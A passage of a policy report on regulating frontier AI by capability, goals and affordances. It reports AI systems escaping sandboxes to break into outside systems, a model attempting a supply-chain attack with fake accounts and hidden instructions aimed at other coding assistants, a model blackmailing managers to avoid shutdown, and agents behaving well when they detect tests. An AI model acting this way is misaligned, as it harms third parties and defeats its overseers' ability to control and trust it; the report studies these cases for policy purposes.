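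A law could take those decisions away from the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, a proposal for the United States, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The proposal is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would check that developers comply. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is ambitious given how much experts still disagree about what counts as a hardened target.

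### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports a result directly relevant to OpenAI's rating. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into by itself. The institute spent five months on the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

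Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find. According to the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra (2026)*, it left none this time, to see whether models could discover a route by themselves. The institute switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking requests, so the results measure the models' ability, not what an ordinary user could get from them.

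| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

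The results leave little doubt that the model can reliably hack this network. A model that succeeded only three times in four on average would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The results are weaker evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. It had automatic security controls but no team of defenders watching for intruders.

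A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The institute plans to test the intended and actual starting points separately in the next version of the range.

The institute considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit OpenAI's second condition well, since the models had only a general goal and worked out their own way through a defended network. The setup error weakens the match, because a model that starts with a foothold has not shown that it can carry out the whole attack. The absence of defenders also matters. When Irregular tested the ability to evade detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, although it did better than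 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. A test on one simulated company also cannot establish OpenAI's other condition, which concerns many real systems.

The choice of test also affects where a threshold falls. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done best in the institute's comparison on The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Sol failed every time on Zero Energy. A rule that used The Last Ones, the older range, might have treated Sol and Astra alike. The institute adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Because tests can understate ability, a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one.

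### Useful abilities and dangerous ones

A common objection to capability thresholds is that they burden useful systems, because most dangerous abilities also have good uses. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that AI can help defenders find flaws and detect intruders, and that the same capabilities can help criminals steal passwords and speed up attacks. A capability test can't separate these uses, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws.

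The release of Astra shows how restrictions on a capable system can burden customers who never meant to attack anyone. OpenAI first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that its monitoring might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks that appear unrelated to security. According to Constantin, the monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computation required.

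The safeguards also do not stop all misuse. In OpenAI's tests with "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other layers of protection besides refusals.

The objection is a good argument against banning every model that crosses a threshold, but a weaker one against rules that vary with the user and the use. A law could require strong protection against theft for any model above the threshold, which would not make the model less useful to a security team, and require identity checks only for those who want its full hacking ability. Similarly, researchers in biology laboratories may handle dangerous organisms, but under conditions that grow stricter with the danger.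 Such rules would still impose some burden, especially on small firms and independent researchers, who may find it harder than a large company to prove that they are legitimate.

Narrow thresholds also help by covering fewer models. A threshold of "can write software" would cover almost every current model, while OpenAI's Critical level covers few. But a narrow definition takes more work to test and can miss a dangerous ability that its drafters did not think of.

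### Ability and harm

Critics can also object that ability alone is a poor predictor of harm. Whether a model causes damage also depends on who can use it, what it can access, what it tends to do and how well its targets defend themselves. A model that can break into Zero Energy may harm nobody if its developer keeps it on a secure computer, while a much less able model can do damage if a careless company gives it the passwords to its customer database.

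During internal hacking tests at OpenAI in 2026, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI states that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. The company's highest threshold is Critical. Astra, the first model to receive that rating, was not involved, so the models responsible had not reached it. A rule that imposed strict containment only at the Critical level would not have applied to them.

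However, those models could not have broken in without considerable hacking skill. For some kinds of harm, a model's ability limits what can go wrong. If a model truly cannot help with a sophisticated cyberattack, a malicious user cannot get that help from it, and changing the model's goals would not make it able to help. Ability is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which models need further examination. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because that also depends on the model's safeguards and the setting in which it is used.

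Another practical advantage of regulating by ability is that a developer can test a model's abilities, such as hacking, before release, when it does not yet know who will use the model or what access they will give it. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot enforce limits on its use after release, so a test before release may be the last point at which a rule can have much effect.

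### The model behind the loan agent

Suppose the AI company in the earlier example has supplied the bank with the 200-billion-parameter model. Training it took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company has to notify the AI Office and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. If the model also proves able to break into networks, the company may have to restrict access to that ability. The bank doesn't take on any of these duties by building a loan agent on top of the model.

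If the bank switches to the model with 30 billion parameters, the presumption of systemic risk under Article 51 disappears. The agent still does the same work, so it stays in the high-risk tier and its legal position doesn't change. If the new model does the job equally well, the switch makes no difference to the people who apply for loans either.

Lawmakers would have trouble naming an ability on which to base a capability threshold for the agent itself. Assessing a loan application takes reading, arithmetic and some knowledge of finance, and almost every current general-purpose model has these. A rule based on that ability would also cover a homework helper that runs on the same model and has never processed a loan application. The bank's agent is different because the bank uses it to decide who gets credit and lets it make payments.

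Capability thresholds are also designed to catch systems that are too good at something dangerous, while a loan agent is more likely to harm applicants because it is not good enough, for instance when it misreads a self-employed person's irregular income. A more capable model might make fewer such mistakes and so treat applicants better, yet it would be closer to the threshold.

The rules on the underlying model would still affect the bank. If the AI company's monitoring wrongly flags the agent's work as suspicious, it may stop the agent halfway through an application, and the bank would need staff who can finish the job. The rules also give the bank some protection, since criminals could use a model with strong hacking skills to attack the bank's network.

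## Regulating by the goals a system might pursue

Some proposals would base legal duties on what a system is likely to do, rather than on what a capability test shows it can do. These proposals often describe likely behavior in terms of the system's goals, but they use "goal" in at least four senses, and a regulator would need different evidence for each.

### Four meanings of "goal"

| Meaning | In the bank's loan agent | Main evidence | Possible rule |
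|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose: the use that the developer states | Deciding on personal loans | Technical documents and marketing | Heavier duties for listed purposes |
| Instruction: what a user tells the system to do | Raise lending and keep defaults low | Prompts and logs | A ban on giving certain instructions |
| Training reward: the quantity that training increases | Points for loans repaid, minus points for defaults | Training code and records | Disclosure of the reward, or a ban on some kinds of training |
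| Propensity: what the system tends to do when it has the choice | Putting off self-employed applicants | Tests and records of use | Compulsory tests, or a ban on certain behaviour |

The EU AI Act relies mainly on intended purpose. Its definition of an AI system also mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but a troubling objective does not by itself make an agent high-risk under the Act. Current rules cover propensities less, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists some and California's definition of a safety incident includes others.

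The loan agent shows how the four can come apart. Suppose the bank trains its agent on past applications, giving it one point for each loan repaid and taking away ten for each default. If an applicant's chance of defaulting is *d*, a loan earns on average (1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 1 − 11*d* points. Lending therefore raises the score only when *d* is below about 9 per cent. Suppose also that four in five self-employed applicants are reliable and default 5 per cent of the time, while the rest default 30 per cent of the time:

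- Default rate for the whole group: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%
- Average points per loan to the whole group: 1 − 11 × 0.10 = −0.10
- Average points per loan to the reliable ones: 1 − 11 × 0.05 = +0.45

An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of applicant apart scores best by lending to none of them. It can do this without refusing anyone, for example by asking self-employed applicants for payslips they do not have until they give up. The bank's records would show withdrawn applications but no unfair refusals. The agent could still raise total lending by approving more people with steady salaries, as the bank told it to.

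The bank's purpose was legitimate, its instruction was lawful and the reward looked sensible, so the problem was visible only in the agent's behaviour. An inspector could not have predicted that behaviour from the reward alone, because an agent that asked for tax returns and used them to pick out the reliable applicants would have scored even higher.

A rule about instructions works best against deliberate misuse. If a manager told the agent to avoid a particular neighbourhood, the log would be proof. The rule is much weaker when the agent finds the harmful method itself. Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. They warn that an agent may put its user's aims above the interests of others, such as customers. In an example from Tech Policy Press, an agent told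 to reduce pain and shorten waiting lists might overprescribe opioids.

### A ban on some long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose the strictest rule of this kind in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The rule would forbid developers to build certain systems at all, because of the goals those systems' design leads them to pursue.

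The proposed ban would apply only to long-term planning agents capable enough to escape human control. As Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024, a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long time.

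An agent that is very good at maximising long-term reward has an incentive to stop people from withholding its reward or switching it off, if it has the opportunity. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward for each day it runs, and its operators have a 1 per cent chance of switching it off each day. Its expected total is about 100 units. A plan that cut the daily chance to 0.1 per cent would raise the expected total to about 1,000, so the agent would gain from the plan even if it had to give up 50 units to carry it out. If the agent were trained to maximise reward over only the next five days, the same plan would add less than a tenth of a unit to its expected total.

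The argument builds on an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, which makes these assumptions about the agent:

- It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring high reward.
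- It can experiment with that signal without great cost.
- Some course of action would let it take over the infrastructure that people depend on.

Given these assumptions, Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control, set its reward to the maximum and keep removing anything that might interrupt it. He considers human extinction a likely side effect.

The assumption about the reward signal is the most open to dispute. Cohen accepts that it is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose. He adds that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. He expects the assumption to hold for capable reinforcement learners because an agent that considers every possible source of reward should earn more in a complicated world. But a system that earned its rewards by finishing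 tasks may have learned to finish tasks without learning to pursue the reward signal itself.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, explains why testing would not settle whether an agent would escape control. The tester has to give the agent an opportunity to escape, and a capable agent might succeed. The tester could use a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised the test would have reason to behave well until its release. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on agents that are fooled would not show how agents that recognise the test would behave.

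Cohen and colleagues propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, with strict government control of the resources needed to build them. The ban applies to building because, they argue, the danger may begin before release. According to the article's abstract, the proposal also includes mandatory reporting and controls on production. On the podcast, Cohen suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the computation and training methods that could produce them. He was vague about the amount of computation, which might be anywhere from 10²⁰-something to 10³⁰-something operations. He proposed treaties with verification for other countries, or limits on their access to hardware. Governments could relax the ban once science offered a way to build such agents safely.

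This combines a capability threshold with a test of design. The ban would cover a system only if it could escape control and its developer had built it to pursue long-term goals.

### Objections to the ban

Cohen admits that the ban would cover some harmless agents. He replies that better research could narrow the category, but that waiting for it would be too dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much people would lose without such agents. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks they would not direct their skill towards superhuman ends. In 2024 he called language models an "unholy hybrid", whose strength came from imitating human text and whose reinforcement learning was weak. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks. The definition would now cover more commercial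 products, so sparing the harmless ones would depend more on the capability threshold.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares the concern about long-term planning but doubts that training computation is the right measure, arguing that an agent's abilities come mainly from the computation it uses while running. He would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate, a criterion that concerns their actions in the world more than their goals.

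A developer could also avoid building an agent and leave that step to someone else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and others, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting. The paper acknowledges that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. A forum post, *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, argues that if developers keep improving tools that forecast and plan, any agent that later gains access to them will be far more effective than it would have been alone. The definition in the *Science* article could arguably cover the combined system, but a regulator would have to look for a short program built around a lawful model, which is much harder to find than a large training run.

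Cohen complains that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without finding fault with either of its main steps, that advanced agents will maximise reward and that doing so requires removing threats. That is a fair criticism of some of his opponents. But if tests cannot show that the most capable agents are safe, they also cannot show that the proposed ban is no longer needed. Regulators would have to rely on a theory to decide when to lift it, and the proposal does not say how they should judge one.

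### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, would avoid asking about an AI system's goals. Their essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) starts with the many laws that depend on what a person intended or knew. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues a newspaper for defamation must show that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a program with no such state of mind wrote the story, the company behind the program might escape liability.

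Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents that work on behalf of people and companies, and judge the conduct by objective standards. A court could compare it with what a reasonable person would have done, or treat the actor as having intended the foreseeable consequences. In their view, responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use the program, and nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human employee with software.

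In the loan agent's case, a court would ask whether a careful lender would have noticed that self-employed people were abandoning their applications and responded to the problem. The court would not have to decide why the agent asked them for payslips. The Dutch data protection authority reasoned similarly about the tax authority's fraud-scoring system.

This approach suits harms that a court can identify and compensate. It offers little protection against the catastrophe that Cohen and colleagues fear, because there might be no court left to hear the case after a successful escape. Under an objective standard, a system's propensities would still be evidence of what the company could have foreseen. If the bank's own tests had shown the agent putting off self-employed applicants, the bank would struggle to argue that releasing the agent was reasonable.

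### Agents designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building respect for the law into AI agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent may be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions, but it refuses to break the law for that principal. The article contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal.

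Liability alone would not eliminate henchmen. A good henchman avoids crimes that would get its principal caught, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but has no reason to avoid a crime that nobody will detect. The article's main concern is henchmen in government, where immunity rules often shield officials and the state from lawsuits. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by henchmen would lose that check.

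The proposal would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, making them "legal actors" that have duties but no rights and so are not legal persons. It would also require developers to design agents that comply with those duties. Earlier writers imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. An agent could therefore look up the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer in difficult cases.

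Fines and liability could discourage people from making or using henchmen. In high-stakes settings such as government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The article also considers technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems. It gives priority to core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and does not demand perfect obedience to every law. An agent might be allowed to take some legal risk.

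The article addresses the objection that imposing duties on software treats a machine like a person. It argues that an agent can understand laws and try to comply with them, which is enough to justify the duties. They may have little practical effect, because an agent has no money to pay a fine. Compliance would depend mostly on a company's duty to design the agent properly.

A law-following loan agent would refuse an order to reject applicants because of their ethnicity. It might still discourage self-employed applicants if no law clearly protected them as a group. The proposal also assumes that an agent able to interpret a rule will apply it while working on a task, which recent tests give some reason to doubt.

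### Behavioural red lines

Russell has also proposed rules that do not depend on determining a system's goals. In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, and in later papers, he called for a list of behaviours that AI systems must never show. His examples of these "red lines" include systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems and helping terrorists to make biological weapons. Developers would have to show, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross these lines. Regulators would take any system that crossed one off the market.

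Most of the AI Act's bans concern what people may use AI for, whereas a red line concerns what the system does, regardless of who uses it or why. The EU's ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent comes close to a red line, since it can apply even if the developer intended something else.

Such a rule must describe behaviour that an observer can recognise. "The loan agent must never send money without a recorded approval" would be a workable red line, but "it must never treat applicants unfairly" would not, because people would disagree about what counts as unfair. Even breaking into computers is hard to define as a red line, because companies pay security firms to do it. The line therefore has to refer to permission, and a system can be wrong about what it has permission to do.

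Russell deliberately puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that does not understand its system well enough to show that it will stay within the limits must improve the system or keep it off the market. According to the AI Security Institute, determining whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do. Russell's rule would require developers to solve that problem before selling their systems.

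### The attack on a software maintainer

The institute (AISI) encountered the problem in its own tests in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says it deliberately ran the hacking tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

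In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target might install. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Its reasoning referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and treated them as part of the simulation. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm, and published a post about the causes, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October.

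Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They wanted to know whether the model attacked because it had made an honest mistake about who was real. During long tasks, software summarises a model's record of its work when the record grows too long for the model to process. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then inserted up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.

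The researchers let the model continue its task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while another program supplied realistic responses from a simulated internet. They separately asked the model whether attacking the maintainer was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked when it continued the task, and did so in all 25 runs with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers also added an explicit prohibition, a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. The prohibition might also work better as part of a user's instructions, where such limits normally appear.

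Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted against their own answers. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

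### Evidence of a biased goal

The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds of argument that did not support the conclusion. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

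All the faulty arguments supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to complete its task. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was wrong. Lack of ability alone doesn't explain the errors well, since less capable Anthropic models gave fewer bad arguments.

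This is good evidence of a propensity, at least in hacking exercises, but weaker evidence of an underlying goal. The replays began in the middle of an attack, so the model may partly have been following the plan in its summary. The evidence about its reasoning comes from the model itself, and Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of a decision has no necessary connection with the truth. The link to training remains a hypothesis, because the researchers had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

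A wider test makes it less likely that the starting point is the whole explanation. The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not complete an attack |
|---|---|---|
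| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their reasons suggest different propensities. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles that a more skilled model might overcome, and OpenAI's later models did attempt deliveries. A regulator that looked only at the scores would treat Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 alike. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning described the responses it received as fabricated. Newer Anthropic models also recognised more often that their behaviour was being tested, which may explain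 part of their improvement.

Russell's burden of proof would be hard to meet by testing alone. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a 1 per cent chance of attempting a delivery in each run would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attempts in 300. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million runs without an attempt, and the result would hold only for situations like those in the test. Developers would also need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works inside or controls that block the behaviour.

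The replays suggest that questioning an agent about the law is a poor way to certify it as law-following. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about an attack and then carry it out. An examiner would have to watch the agent at work, preferably on a long, difficult task where the easiest route is unlawful. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning may not be enough either. In a similar incident during one of Anthropic's tests, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

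The bank could use the same replay method on its loan agent. It could give the agent the same applications with and without the instruction to raise lending, then compare how many self-employed people the agent asked for payslips. If the requests stopped without the instruction, the bank would know the instruction had contributed to them. If they continued, the bank would have to look at the training reward or the data. In either case, it could fix the problem without deciding whether the agent had a goal of avoiding self-employed people.

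## Regulating by how a system acts on the world

An AI loan agent that tends to discourage self-employed applicants does little harm if it can only write notes for a clerk, but much more if it corresponds with every applicant itself. The model's abilities and propensities are the same in both cases, and only its affordances (what it can reach and change) differ. Some researchers would therefore tie legal duties to an AI system's affordances and to how closely people supervise it.

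### How permissions change the danger

An agent acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system, and its permissions limit how it can use them. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records but not delete them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails and told it to advance a broad goal. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information it had also found there unless they cancelled the plan. Without access to the emails, the same model would not have known about the shutdown or had any information to use as a threat.

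The damage also depends on how fast an agent works, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo its actions. Suppose the bank's agent pays out 60 loans an hour, day and night, at an average of 8,000 euros. A software update then makes it miss forged payslips, so that 5 per cent of its loans go to fraudsters:

- Loss per hour: 60 × 5% × 8,000 = 24,000 euros
- Loss if staff notice after a day: 24 × 24,000 = 576,000 euros
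- Loss if the bank had capped payments at 1 million euros a day: 5% × 1,000,000 = 50,000 euros

A clerk who made the same mistake on 14 loans a day would lose about 5,600 euros. If the bank held every payment for two days, staff who found the fault after one day could stop all of the agent's bad loans. The bank could set any of these limits without using a better model.

### The case against product-centred rules

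Gardhouse and colleagues call the EU AI Act "artifact-centric" because its duties attach to a model or system, and because it assumes people can identify the risks in advance and trace them to particular companies. The heaviest duties mostly depend on a system's intended purpose or its model's training compute, but an agent's risks can grow without a change in either.

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to sort invoices, and its IT department later connects the assistant to the bank account so that it can pay them. The assistant can now send the company's money to a fraudster, but it stays in the same regulatory tier because the model's training compute hasn't changed and Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list paying invoices as a high-risk use.

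The argument is weaker for systems that are already high-risk. The developer of a credit-scoring agent must manage its risks throughout its life, so the developer could not ignore a new ability to make payments. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most powerful models should also test them with tools attached. But those developers cannot foresee every tool customers will add, and the companies that make these tools often fall outside the Act's main categories.

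Gardhouse and colleagues propose that regulators first look at the surroundings in which agents operate, including their tools, permissions and interfaces. Regulators should then use the law that already governs those surroundings, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation. For the invoice assistant, this would mean asking who authorised the payments and how the company's contract with its bank treats fraud.

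The proposal is brief, leaves the details to future work, and gives no way to decide which agents need the most attention. Laws in California and New York avoid that problem by placing their heavier duties on large developers, but this can miss a highly capable agent from a small company. Several other researchers have tried to classify the agents themselves.

### Four dimensions of an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It adapts its autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

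| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
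| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different mental skills |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it in others | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human mental work |
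| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | Can also create its own goals and interpret vague ones | Does every kind of human mental work |

Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment. It depends on how large a change the agent can make and on whether the environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, for instance by advising them. In a physical environment, it handles real objects without human help.

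| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only: changes nothing | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Minor: local, temporary changes | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial, lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Each dimension affects a different part of regulation. Autonomy determines how closely people should watch an agent. Periodic review may be enough at level 1, while level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Efficacy determines how strong the agent's safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check the agent's work. An inspector can compare a summary with the original document, but checking a long plan that trades off several aims may require tools for examining the model's internal reasoning. Generality affects whether rules for one industry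 are enough.

The scheme distinguishes systems that a single scale of "advanced AI" would group together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless car level 4 for autonomy and efficacy but only level 2 for generality. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, level 3 for generality and level 2 for autonomy and efficacy. They stress that a model's profile can change greatly when it gains new tools.

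The efficacy table is less precise than it looks. Apart from the top row, the level rises by one with each step up in impact and with each step from simulated to mediated to physical, but nothing shows that these steps add equal danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as a starting point that needs refinement.

The table also has a gap that matters for banks. A money transfer needs no human intermediary and involves no tangible object, so it fits neither the mediated nor the physical column. The same difficulty arises with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer. The paper rates that system E.3, meaning that it works mainly in a mediated environment but can affect the world more directly. A law would need a separate category for direct digital actions, with levels based on how much loss they can cause and how easy they are to reverse.

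### Five roles for the user

A simpler approach is to ask what the user still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user. It illustrates its five levels with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising an article.
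2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user can edit the agent's plan or take over any of its tasks.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences or expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password, or when it needs consent for a consequential action.
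5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off in an emergency, but cannot otherwise change what it does.

On this view, autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask its user before every step. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from access to tools. A program that runs a calculator all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do very little, and an agent with many tools may still consult its user constantly. A regulator would therefore need to know both the user's role and the agent's permissions.

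Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make the levels enforceable. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests and then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment.

Companies can also use the levels internally. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to classify the agents a firm builds for itself, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But a law would have to specify which scale it means, because scales can use the same term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, lists another in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the *user*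 is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads the work.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is mainly about AI that could replace people or escape their control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many tasks) and intelligence (doing them well). He sorts systems into tiers by how many of these properties are strong, an approach the Future of Life Institute (2025) also promotes.

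| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Evidence that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Stronger guarantees, including that people can control the system |
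| RT-4 | Also above a cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also proposes liability rules. Creating or operating a system that is highly general, capable and autonomous would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The companies responsible would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if they had taken reasonable care, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would apply if developers kept a system weak in one of the three properties or kept its computation well below the cap, which would give them a reason to build narrower or more closely supervised tools.

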